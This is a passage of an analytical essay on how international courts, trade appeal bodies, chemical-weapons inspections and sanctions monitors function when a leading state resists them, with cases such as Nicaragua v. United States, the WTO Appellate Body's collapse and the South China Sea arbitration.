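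The pattern for national judges has continued since then. The ICJ decided the substance of eighteen cases between 2005 and 2016, and judges from or chosen by the parties supported their side 31 times out of 35. All four exceptions came in unanimous decisions on the main claims. The other judges in those cases showed no clear preference for countries whose wealth or political systems were similar to those of their own, though eighteen cases are too few to rule one out.

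Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, looked instead for political camps among the judges. He placed judges on a scale based on their votes in divided decisions up to January 2023, and compared it with a scale of governments based on their votes in the UN General Assembly. Both scales showed the same main division, between countries closer to the West and countries opposed to it. Judges from more pro-Western states were less likely to support anti-Western parties. Dyevre left out unanimous votes, which give no information about how judges differ, so his results do not show how often politics divides the Court.

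This evidence does not prove that national judges vote on instructions. A government can choose a judge ad hoc whose published views already support its case, and 33 of the 35 national judges between 2005 and 2016 were ad hoc. Lawyers trained in the same country may also share assumptions about what the law requires.

### When a national vote changes the result

If neither party has a judge on the Court, each can choose one, which brings the total to seventeen. When those two vote for opposite sides, whichever party wins the votes of eight of the fifteen regular judges wins the case, as it would have without the two added judges.

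A leading state is more likely to have a judge on the court already. If it does and its opponent chooses one, there are sixteen judges, fourteen with no tie to either side. The national votes again cancel out, and the case ties at eight to eight only if the other fourteen split evenly. The International Court of Justice's *Presidency* explains that the president then has a casting vote. A president who comes from one of the parties must hand over the chair for that case. If the opponent could not choose a judge, the leading state would need only seven of the other fourteen votes for a majority.

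The Court's 1986 decision for Nicaragua against the United States shows how little one vote may matter. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissented, but the Court rejected the main American defence by twelve votes to three. The other two dissenters came from Britain and Japan, both American allies, which fits Dyevre's pattern. A leading state would gain much more from several sympathetic judges than from one judge of its own nationality.

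A few judges did decide a case in 1966. Ethiopia and Liberia had sued South Africa over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia. The two judges ad hoc took opposite sides, the court split seven to seven, and the president, Percy Spender of Australia, used his casting vote to dismiss the case. Three regular judges had not taken part because of a death, an illness and a disputed disqualification. Five years later the court, with several new members, advised by thirteen votes to two that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal. The other judges would matter even more in a dispute between the United States and China, since it would follow the main division that Dyevre found.

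### How the WTO's appeal court lost its members

Under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a losing state could block a panel's ruling, because the ruling took effect only if every member accepted it. To prevent this, the WTO's founders reversed the rule from 1995, so that a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. Because almost every ruling would now take effect, they added a court of appeal, the Appellate Body, to correct panels' legal mistakes.

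The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. They served four-year terms, renewable once. The WTO's member governments had to appoint or reappoint each one by consensus, so any government could block a nominee.

In 2016, under President Barack Obama, the United States used this power to refuse a sitting member, Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, a second term, citing his rulings. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment, and by October 2018 only three members remained, just enough to hear an appeal. The terms of two of them ended on 10 December 2019, and the last member, Hong Zhao of China, left in November 2020.

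### The American case against the Appellate Body

American officials of both parties argued that the Appellate Body had broken the agreement that created it. Its members were not allowed to add to or reduce the rights and duties that governments had negotiated, and they were supposed to finish appeals within ninety days. From 2011 they often took longer without asking the governments in the dispute. Some members continued to hear appeals after their terms had ended, under a procedural rule that the Appellate Body had written itself. According to the United States, members also reviewed facts that were for the panels to decide, answered questions they did not need to answer and treated their own past decisions as binding precedents.

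The United States cared most about its defences against cheap imports. A state may charge extra duties when a foreign company dumps goods, meaning that it sells them abroad for less than it charges at home. Suppose a company sells one item abroad for $10 below its home price and another for $10 above. On average there is no dumping, but the United States treated the second difference as zero, which gave an average of $5 per item. The Appellate Body repeatedly rejected this method, known as zeroing. American officials replied that negotiators had left the question open, and that the agreement required panels to accept a government's reading if it was one of several permissible ones.

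They also objected to a 2011 ruling that majority government ownership alone did not make a Chinese company a public body, which made it harder to treat cheap supplies from such companies as subsidies. In theory the members could correct a bad interpretation by a three-quarters vote, but they had never done so. If the judges went too far, a government had few ways to stop them except through appointments.

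Other governments accepted some of these complaints. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted rules on deadlines, precedent and the review of facts. The United States rejected them, arguing that new rules would not help when the Appellate Body had ignored the old ones. Critics of the United States point out that the agreement also requires members to fill vacancies as they arise, so the United States was breaking it too. They add that every court has to interpret vague texts, and that judges cannot be independent if a government can remove them for their decisions.

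The American complaints about deadlines and expired terms are strong, and the argument about zeroing is at least reasonable. But the United States was a party to many of the disputes behind these objections. It acted as judge in its own case when it decided alone that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers and then closed it. This also took away the right of appeal in disputes that did not concern the United States.

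### Appealing to an empty court

Under WTO rules, a panel's ruling does not take effect until any appeal is finished. The WTO's appeals court has no members, so a state that loses before a panel can block the ruling indefinitely by appealing. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The winner then cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

The United States appealed to the empty court in October 2020, after a panel had ruled against its tariffs on Chinese goods. China did the same to the United States in September 2023, in a dispute over China's retaliatory duties. Saudi Arabia had also appealed the ruling on the pirate broadcaster that copied Qatari programmes. Any member can do this, although only the United States has kept the court empty, and American exporters can lose when other members do it. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form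 key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the United States has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member.

Members still use the panels. In March 2026 the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said that governments had brought 22 new disputes in two years, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. In that time members adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight other disputes themselves. Mail & Guardian counted four appeals into the void in the year to September 2026. The possibility of such an appeal probably influences settlements too, since a complainant may accept less if it knows the other side can freeze a ruling.

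On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 of the WTO's 166 members, proposed for the 102nd time that members start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States refused again. It said that it had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, and that the Appellate Body should not operate fully while members were still discussing reform, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Colombia replied that reform talks were no reason to leave the seats empty. One idea in those talks is to make panel reports final, which would end appeals to a body that cannot hear them but leave nobody to correct a panel's mistakes.

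At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on Brazilian goods. The United States objected, which a party can do only once. If Brazil asks again, the panel will go ahead unless every member, including Brazil, opposes it. Brazil can get a hearing and a reasoned ruling, but if it wins, the United States can still appeal to the appeal court, which has no judges.

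### The substitute court

In 2020 a group that included the European Union, China, Brazil, Canada and Australia created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement to replace the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. It uses a clause in the WTO's rules that lets two parties send a dispute to arbitration. In disputes with one another, members agree not to go to the Appellate Body, where an appeal would leave the case unresolved. Three arbitrators from a standing list of ten hear each appeal, and their award binds the parties without a vote by the other WTO members, so the United States cannot block it.

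Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. In March 2026, EIN Presswire gave the membership as 61, counting the EU's states separately. The latest to join by then were Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova. The United States and India have stayed out.

The arrangement had decided two appeals by then. In 2022 arbitrators largely upheld a ruling for the European Union against Colombia's duties on frozen fries. The other case, decided in July 2025, is more relevant because China was the accused state. Chinese courts had ordered owners of mobile-phone patents not to pursue lawsuits abroad. A panel mostly rejected the EU's complaint, but the arbitrators reversed the panel on the main point and ruled against China.

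China had joined voluntarily and let the appeal go ahead, which shows that a very powerful state will sometimes accept a court it could have avoided. But the stakes were moderate, and China, as a large exporter, gains from stable rules in its dealings with the other members. Okonjo-Iweala argued that the promise not to appeal into the void matters more than the number of appeals, which makes sense because parties that expect a binding decision have more reason to settle. However, no state, including China, can use the arrangement against the United States.

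### The tribunal that southern African governments closed

The United States closed the Appellate Body against the wishes of most members. The leaders of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional organisation in which South Africa has the largest economy, acted together to close its tribunal. The tribunal had opened in Namibia in 2005 and heard complaints from individuals as well as states.

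Mike Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer, went to the tribunal after Zimbabwe's government had taken his farm, and dozens of other farmers joined him. Zimbabwe had changed its constitution to stop its courts from hearing challenges to such seizures. In November 2008 the tribunal ruled that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to justice, discriminated against them by race and owed them compensation. Zimbabwe's government refused to comply and defended the seizures as a correction of colonial land theft. It also argued that the tribunal had no authority because too few states had ratified its protocol.

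The tribunal reported the refusal to the SADC summit, where the heads of government meet. In August 2010 the leaders ordered an outside review of the tribunal and did not reappoint judges whose terms had expired. The review supported the tribunal's authority, but in May 2011 the leaders barred the tribunal from hearing any cases, and in 2012 they decided that a future tribunal would hear only disputes between states. South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully in taking part, but the ruling did not reopen the tribunal.

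Zimbabwe was not the leading state and could not have closed the tribunal alone. It succeeded because the other leaders, including South Africa's, went along. Some sympathised with Zimbabwe's land policy, and all governed countries whose citizens could have sued next.

### Safeguards against empty seats

The rules for filling seats differ most in what happens when governments cannot agree.

| Body | Who normally fills the seats | If they fail to agree |
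|---|---|---|
| ICJ | Majorities in the General Assembly and Security Council | Sitting judges stay until replaced |
| Appellate Body | All WTO members, by consensus | Seats stay empty |
| WTO panels | The parties | The director-general appoints |
| Panels under the North American trade agreement | The parties | A draw by lot |
| Law of the sea arbitration | The parties | The president of the law of the sea tribunal appoints |
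| SADC tribunal | The heads of government | Seats stay empty |

Long fixed terms protect judges from pressure, but governments closed both the Appellate Body and SADC's tribunal by letting fixed terms run out. Fixed terms therefore need a rule for what happens when they expire. Under the ICJ's Statute, judges stay in office until they are replaced. If the Appellate Body had had the same rule, the United States could not have emptied it by refusing consensus. But a government that liked the sitting members could then have blocked their replacements, and Washington would have objected even more strongly to judges serving past their terms. The rule would probably not have saved SADC's tribunal, since the leaders were united enough to dismiss the judges outright. Any body whose mandate needs regular renewal has the same weakness. Russia ended the UN's expert panel on North Korea in 2024 by vetoing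 its renewal.

Filling the seats by majority vote would have saved the Appellate Body more simply. Some trade lawyers suggested this under the WTO's general voting rules, but members never tried it. They valued consensus and feared that the United States would leave if outvoted.

In North America, automatic appointment has worked in a dispute with the United States. In 2000 Mexico asked for a panel on its access to the American sugar market under the old regional trade agreement. The United States never named its panellists, so the panel never met. Under the agreement that replaced it in 2020, a draw by lot fills any place a party leaves empty. In a report published in January 2023, a panel formed under the new rules found for Mexico and Canada in a dispute with the United States over car parts. The United States did not try to block that panel, so the case is not a full test of the new rules,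 but blocking it would have achieved little.

Drawing lots requires a list of people whom all the members trust. Trade lawyers are plentiful, but many experts on frontier AI have worked for a few American and Chinese companies or still do. A list for AI disputes would be shorter than one for trade disputes, and its independence would be harder to defend.

An outside authority can also fill the seats when a leading state boycotts the case. After China refused to take part in the arbitration the Philippines started in 2013, the president of the law of the sea tribunal, Shunji Yanai, appointed four of the five arbitrators, and the case went ahead. China then attacked Yanai's neutrality because he was a former Japanese diplomat and Japan had its own island dispute with China. A treaty can reduce this problem by naming in advance a substitute to make the appointments when the usual official comes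 from a country with a related dispute.

Most of these rules ensure that judges are available but do little to make them good or impartial. Oyarzabal proposes independent checks and public hearings for ICJ candidates, similar to those at the International Criminal Court, where a committee of experts interviews candidates and reports to the member states. He would also like Security Council members, who now vote in both the Council and the General Assembly, to vote only once. Any permanent member could block an amendment to the Court's Statute, but neither change requires one. The voting change would still need restraint from the permanent members, who have the most to lose from it.

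## Establishing the facts inside a leading state

A fully staffed court can still lack evidence, because outsiders normally need a leading state's permission to reach the laboratories, documents and witnesses on its territory. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, tried to solve this by agreeing in advance to let inspectors in when another member requests an inspection.

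### How a challenge inspection works

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regularly inspects sites that members have declared to it, such as chemical plants. These routine inspections can't catch a state that hides a site, so Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not.

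The request goes to the OPCW's director-general and to its Executive Council, a political body of 41 member states. The requesting state must name the site and explain what violation it suspects and why. The director-general then picks a team that includes no nationals of the requesting or inspected state. An annex to the treaty, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the deadlines.

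| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The director-general tells the accused state which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The accused state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | It accepts the requested boundary of the site or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | It has brought the team to the boundary |
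| 108 hours after arrival | It has let the team inside |
| Up to 84 hours of inspection | The team finishes, unless the accused state agrees to more time |

The 108-hour limit includes 36 hours to reach the site and 72 to negotiate its boundary. If the inspection team and the accused state still disagree, the state's boundary applies, but it must include the whole area named in the request. Including the inspection itself, the process can last eight days from the team's arrival.

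That leaves time to hide things. Inspectors can watch the exits and take samples just outside the boundary, but they may not search private cars. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes a practice inspection at a chemical plant where dozens of vehicles drove out at a shift change and the team could not check them all. The book, which records a workshop where 28 experts worked through an imaginary inspection, also notes that the US Department of Defense regarded the full 108 hours as an absolute right, but others disputed this.

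Inside the site, the inspectors and the accused state negotiate over what the inspectors may see under a system called managed access. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to substances on the treaty's lists. If it keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way, for instance by lifting part of the cover. The inspectors also report how much access they received, so other members learn of any obstruction. British officials who ran trial inspections at their own government's sites concluded that even the most sensitive buildings could allow some form of access.

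### The vote to stop an inspection

Most councils must vote for an investigation before it can start. But under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it within 12 hours because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, and neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote.

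To stop the inspection, the accused state needs the votes of three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, which means 31 votes. If both parties sit on the Council, those votes must come from the other 39 members, so any nine of them can save the inspection by voting against stopping it, abstaining or staying away. Under the Council's ordinary rule, which requires two-thirds of all members, an inspection would need 28 votes in favour, and the accused state could block it with the help of only 13 others.

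The advantage ends after the inspection, when the Council must decide by its ordinary two-thirds rule whether a violation took place. Article IX does not exclude the parties from that vote. A leading state that failed to stop an inspection could still prevent a finding against itself, but it could not keep the inspectors' report from the other members, because the director-general sends it to all of them.

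Seats on the Council therefore still matter. Russia lost its seat in 2023 by a single vote. TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026) reports that in November 2026 it failed for the fourth time to win one, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. Britain had argued in its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* (2025) that a state which breaks the treaty should not help decide how to apply it.

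TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026) reported an objection by Russia's representative that states with the same military interests now held more than a third of the seats on the Council. His complaint has some merit. A bloc with 14 seats, just over a third, could protect any of its members from a finding, because the other 27 members would be one short of the 28 needed for a decision. But Russia's lack of a seat makes no difference to a vote on inspecting Russia, because it could not take part in that vote anyway.

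### Why no state has requested one

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although several have made accusations that seem to call for one. The United States publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of breaking the treaty, and Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay.

Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* gives several reasons why states hold back from requesting inspections. The requesting state may have to reveal intelligence. The inspectors may find nothing, especially if nobody knows exactly where to look, and a guilty state could then claim that they had cleared it. The accused state can retaliate by demanding an inspection of a sensitive site in the requesting state. Many governments prefer to raise their suspicions privately. Each year without an inspection also makes the first one look more hostile.

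Syria showed how strong this reluctance is. It joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, led Western governments to threaten air strikes. The Executive Council told inspectors to visit any site that a member linked to Syria's weapons programme, and gave itself no power to stop such a visit. Trapp (2019) notes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that no member requested one of these visits either, even when reports of new attacks appeared in 2014. Governments feared the political risks and thought that a failed inspection could damage the procedure itself.

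The director-general instead agreed with the Syrian government on two missions, one to investigate the attacks and the other to check Syria's list of weapons. This got inspectors into the country, but the scope of their work depended on what Syria, and later its ally Russia, would accept. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new authorities found large quantities of undeclared weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Syria had declared 26 sites, and the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* puts the number of other suspected sites at more than 100. Challenge inspections might have missed many of these too, because each request has to name a place.

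Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he decides that the inspection may threaten national security. Before a challenge inspection without consent, the government must persuade a judge to issue a criminal search warrant. The Senate also required that no chemical samples leave the country, so foreign laboratories can't confirm a disputed result. India gave itself a similar right.

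The warrant rule is defensible, because the US constitution protects people and companies from unreasonable searches and the treaty allows for such protections. The president's power to refuse is much harder to reconcile with the treaty, which lets a state cover secret equipment but not turn inspectors away. Nobody knows whether a president would use this power against a challenge inspection. A government considering requesting one would still have to take a possible refusal into account, and Russia or China could cite the American law to justify a refusal of its own.

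### Nuclear inspections by invitation

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 openly treats its members unequally. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that none of their nuclear material goes into weapons.

The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards only by voluntary offer. Each lists civilian facilities that the agency may inspect, leaves out military ones and can later remove any facility from the list. President Lyndon Johnson made the American offer in 1967 because countries such as West Germany complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. The offers were meant to answer that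 complaint, not to settle accusations against the five. The IAEA inspects only a few of the listed facilities because it has little money to spare for checking that a nuclear power is not moving civilian uranium into weapons.

The leading states also help to judge other states. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, and the agency's statute gives some of the seats to the states most advanced in nuclear technology. In practice the five keep their seats while most other countries take turns. No member has a veto, and a simple majority can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement. In September 2026, after an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, its first such referral in twenty years.

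The IAEA's inspection system treats states unequally, but the agency inspects hundreds of facilities every year, whereas the OPCW has never carried out a challenge inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states had strong reasons to support checks on other countries, and they supplied much of the money and expertise. The system gives states without nuclear weapons useful information about their neighbours, but it would not help in a dispute over what one of the five was doing in its own weapons laboratories.

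### Monitors whose mandate runs out

An accused state that has let monitors in can often remove them later by refusing to renew their mandate. In 2014 the OSCE sent unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine with Russia's consent. They patrolled the front line in the east and recorded ceasefire violations with cameras and drones, though they generally did not say who was to blame. Each extension of the mission required consensus among the OSCE's member states, so Russia could block it.

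Russia accused the monitors of favouring Ukraine, and Russian-backed separatists often restricted their movements. The OSCE evacuated its international staff after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Russia then refused to extend the mandate, which ran out on 31 March. Heavy fighting would have kept monitors away from many places anyway, but without a mandate they could not return when conditions allowed. A separatist court later sentenced two of the mission's Ukrainian employees to thirteen years in prison.

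In September 2026 Russia and China ended the UN panel of experts that was supposed to investigate violations of sanctions on Iran. The legal dispute went back to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Security Council had added a procedure known as snapback. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by themselves.

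Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint in August 2025, and they hold that the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China reject the complaint as invalid. They say the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when the Council's resolution on the deal expired, and that a panel to monitor them had no legal basis. Britain replied that the sanctions remained binding on every UN member. If the complaint was valid, the sanctions returned about three weeks before the resolution expired, but the Council has no judge who could decide whether it was valid.

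The United States, which had been at war with Iran since February, proposed extending the panel for a year. The National (2026) reported that eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal. American critics of the veto said the panel would have exposed forbidden military cooperation between Iran and its partners, and Britain accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reported that, at the General Assembly's debate on the veto, China's delegate blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and two rounds of strikes on Iran during negotiations.

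By then the panel had been unable to work for a year because Council members could not agree on its experts (Arab News, 2026). Diplomats told The National that Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates the UN secretariat proposed in April. The sanctions committee also had no chair. Snapback could restore sanctions without a vote, but the Council still had to agree on the experts and hold a further vote to renew their mandate, and the drafters had not protected those steps from a veto.

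Members can sometimes replace monitors through another body. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed Syrian forces for chemical attacks. The following June, a conference of all OPCW members, where no state has a veto, told the secretariat to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The decision passed with 82 votes, well over the required two-thirds. According to Trapp, some members regarded it as a disguised amendment to the treaty. The secretariat's investigators nevertheless went on to find that Syria's air force had carried out several attacks.

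After Russia ended the UN expert panel on North Korea in 2024, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other states set up their own monitoring team. The team does not need Russia's consent, but the other ten members are all American partners, so a government that doubts their motives can dismiss the team's reports more easily than a UN panel's.

### Evidence that needs no permission

Satellites can photograph sites inside a leading state without its consent. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert near Yumen. The images showed where the silos were and how fast work was progressing, but not how many would hold missiles. Similarly, satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not which AI model a company is training there. Access to images can also depend on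 another leading state. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that a US government programme had been supplying.

Open records can reveal what a government planned or paid for. In August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment of China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in the Xinjiang region. The office drew on Chinese laws, official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people, and concluded that China's detention of members of these groups might amount to crimes against humanity. China called this disinformation. In October the UN Human Rights Council voted nineteen to seventeen, with eleven abstentions, against debating the findings. The proposal would have failed even without China's vote against it. Records are also limited as evidence because governments can remove them from public view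 and a budget does not show what guards did to prisoners.

Governments' spies and laboratories can learn things that no satellite or public document will show, but other states often can't check the evidence, and the accuser may be wrong. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States alleged that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical weapons in Indochina and Afghanistan. The UN General Assembly responded by setting up a group of experts, as a National Defense University publication recounts. The experts could not confirm the allegations. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later argued that yellow spots in Indochina, which American officials had taken for a poison, were bee droppings. The US government never withdrew the charge.

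A minority of members can also start an inquiry under the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism, which dates from 1991. A member with the support of nine others can send up to three experts to investigate a particularly serious threat to human rights in another member state. The accused state may choose one of the experts but can't stop the inquiry. In 2018 sixteen members used the mechanism to investigate killings and torture in Chechnya, a republic within Russia. Russia refused to cooperate, so the only expert, the Austrian lawyer Wolfgang Benedek, worked without access to Chechnya. He still found enough evidence to confirm the main allegations.

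The mechanism can produce a reasoned report even when the accused state objects, which makes it one of the better designs for dealing with a leading state. It does not give experts access to prisons or archives. Experts who rely on refugees and outside records can more easily establish that abuses took place than how many there were or who ordered them. The experts are independent, but the states that support an inquiry may be rivals of the accused state.

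In October 2023 seven OPCW members formally asked Russia to explain reports that its troops were using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia denied it and accused Ukraine, and the OPCW took no further action, according to FDD (2024), a hawkish Washington think tank. In May 2024 the OPCW called both sides' claims "insufficiently substantiated" and said that neither side had asked it to investigate, The Kyiv Independent reported.

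Ukraine then invited OPCW experts to help. Laboratories found CS, a tear gas the treaty bans in warfare, in samples from the front. But the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* reports that the experts' mandate did not include establishing where the gas grenades came from. The United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent, after an American government laboratory tested a Ukrainian gas mask filter (FDD, 2025).

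In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, which blamed Russian forces for using tear gas. Britain said in a statement to OPCW members, published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, that the OPCW secretariat had confirmed the investigation's methods met its standards. Britain wants the OPCW to identify those responsible itself. An OPCW finding would carry more weight than one by a side in the war, though Russia would probably reject both.

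*Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that another member could request a challenge inspection on Ukrainian territory. A state can't request one on its own territory, but Ukraine could welcome inspectors requested by a partner. They could collect samples and question witnesses in places under Ukrainian control without Russia's permission, but they still couldn't obtain the Russian units' orders and supply records.

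## Getting a ruling obeyed

International judges have no police to carry out their decisions. UN members promise in the Charter to comply with the ICJ's judgments in cases they are party to, and the winner can ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment. Tribunals under the law of the sea convention don't have that support. The United States refused to obey an ICJ ruling in 1986, and China refused to obey a ruling by a law of the sea tribunal in 2016.

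### The United States and Nicaragua

In the early 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. On 6 April 1984 it tried to exclude Central American disputes from the Court's jurisdiction for two years. Nicaragua sued three days later. The United States had promised in its 1946 declaration to give six months' notice before ending its consent, and the judges ruled that this promise was binding. In May they ordered the United States to stop blocking the ports, and in November they ruled that they could hear the case.

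The United States argued the question of jurisdiction in full and withdrew from the case only after losing on it. It announced its withdrawal in January 1985, and in October it ended its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects 'Compulsory' World Court Jurisdiction* (1985) reports the reasons given by Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. He called the 1946 decision to accept compulsory jurisdiction an experiment that had not worked. More than half of UN members had accepted it at the time, but by 1985 only about 26 per cent did, and the Soviet Union and most of its allies never had. Paul Reichler, one of Nicaragua's American lawyers, asked when the Soviet Union had become a role model for the United States. Sofaer also objected to governments using the Court for publicity.

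Sofaer reasonably objected that the United States could be sued while its main rival could not. But this had been true for decades, and the United States acted on it only after losing an important ruling.

The judges carried on without the Americans. They heard five witnesses for Nicaragua, and their Statute required them to satisfy themselves that its claims were sound. They rejected its claim that the United States was responsible for everything the contras had done. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, decided on 27 June 1986, the International Court of Justice also rejected the American defence that the United States had been helping Nicaragua's neighbours defend themselves. It found that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, and that it owed reparation.

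Nicaragua then went to the Security Council. The United States vetoed a first draft in July, by a vote that Vereinte Nationen (1987), a German journal on the UN, gives as eleven to one with three abstentions. On 28 October it vetoed a second draft by the same vote. That draft, proposed by five members, called for "full and immediate compliance". According to the UN Security Council's record of the October meeting, the American ambassador, Vernon Walters, argued that the Court had never had jurisdiction and that the draft ignored the Sandinistas' own aggression. Britain abstained for political reasons but did not challenge the draft on legal grounds. The ambassador of Ghana, which had co-sponsored the draft, regretted the veto but twice acknowledged that it was lawful.

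He was probably right, because the duty to abstain does not cover the Council's power to enforce ICJ judgments, which comes from a different chapter of the Charter. A permanent member that loses a case can therefore veto enforcement against itself. Six days later the General Assembly made the same call for compliance. By then Congress had approved another $100 million for the contras.

In 1988 Nicaragua submitted its claim for reparation, which The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* puts at $370.2 million. The United States ignored the claim. In 1990 Nicaraguans voted out the Sandinistas and elected Violeta Chamorro, whom Washington supported. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Do great powers comply with arbitral rulings?* describes an understanding under which the United States provided about $500 million in aid and Nicaragua dropped the case. The Court removed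 the case from its list in September 1991.

The Inquirer counts this as compliance because Nicaragua was satisfied in the end. That is generous, since the United States never accepted the judgment and gave the money to a friendly government that had replaced the one it had been trying to overthrow. The United States would probably have sent aid to Chamorro without the court case, though the claim did give her something to bargain with.

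### China and the South China Sea

China claims rights over most of the South China Sea, within a boundary marked on its maps by nine dashes. The Philippines challenged this claim in January 2013 under the law of the sea convention, and China refused to take part. The convention allows a case to continue without one of the parties, but before ruling, the arbitrators must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is "well founded in fact and law".

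The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016) describes the tribunal's procedure. China had published a paper arguing that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction, so the arbitrators treated it as a formal objection and held a separate hearing on it. They questioned the Philippines about possible problems China had not raised. They also appointed their own experts and obtained old records and surveys from British and French archives, which they sent to China and the Philippines for comment.

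China's main argument was that the case was really about who owned the islands. The convention does not cover ownership, and China had used its right to exclude disputes over sea boundaries. The arbitrators accepted both limits but decided most of the case within them. Under the convention, an island has rights to resources for 200 nautical miles around it only if it can support people or an economic life of its own. The arbitrators found that nothing in the Spratly Islands met this test. Even if China owned the Spratlys, they could not give it a claim to certain waters off the Philippines, so the tribunal could assign those waters to the Philippines without drawing a boundary.

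The unanimous award, issued on 12 July 2016, went heavily against China. The arbitrators found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights to resources within the nine-dash line. They also found that China had interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration, built an artificial island in Philippine waters and severely damaged coral reefs. They declined to rule on a stand-off between Philippine marines and Chinese ships at Second Thomas Shoal, because China had excluded disputes over military activities from arbitration.

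RUSI's *A Dispute about Legality, or a Political Onslaught?* reports that Chinese officials called the decision "a political farce" and that a vice foreign minister complained that no Asian had sat on the tribunal. The five arbitrators came from Ghana, France, Poland, the Netherlands and Germany. China could have named one of them but chose not to.

Since then China has kept its bases, including the one on Mischief Reef, which the arbitrators had placed in the Philippines' zone. Rodrigo Duterte, who became the Philippine president two weeks before the award, put it aside in the hope of Chinese investment. That October China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, where the arbitrators had found they had traditional rights. China presented this as a friendly gesture, but its coast guard later drove Filipino boats away with water cannon, and in June 2024 a Filipino sailor lost a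 thumb in a clash at Second Thomas Shoal. In September 2025 China declared a nature reserve at Scarborough.

The ICJ and the tribunal both kept to their procedures when the accused state was absent, but neither could make the losing state obey. Their judgments were probably more careful because nobody was there to argue the other side.

### Do great powers ever obey?

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2016) had predicted China's refusal in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict*, arguing that China would only be doing what other great powers did. No permanent member of the Security Council, he wrote, had ever accepted an international court's ruling when it thought the ruling infringed its sovereignty or national security. He cited the Nicaragua case, a British dispute with Mauritius and Russia's seizure of a Greenpeace ship. He wrongly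 said that the United States vetoed six resolutions on the Nicaragua judgment; it vetoed two.

Tommy Koh, a Singaporean diplomat, replied in *The great powers and the rule of law* (2016) with a list of cases, including several in which a great power had lost and complied. The National Interest and the Inquirer added India, which is not a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

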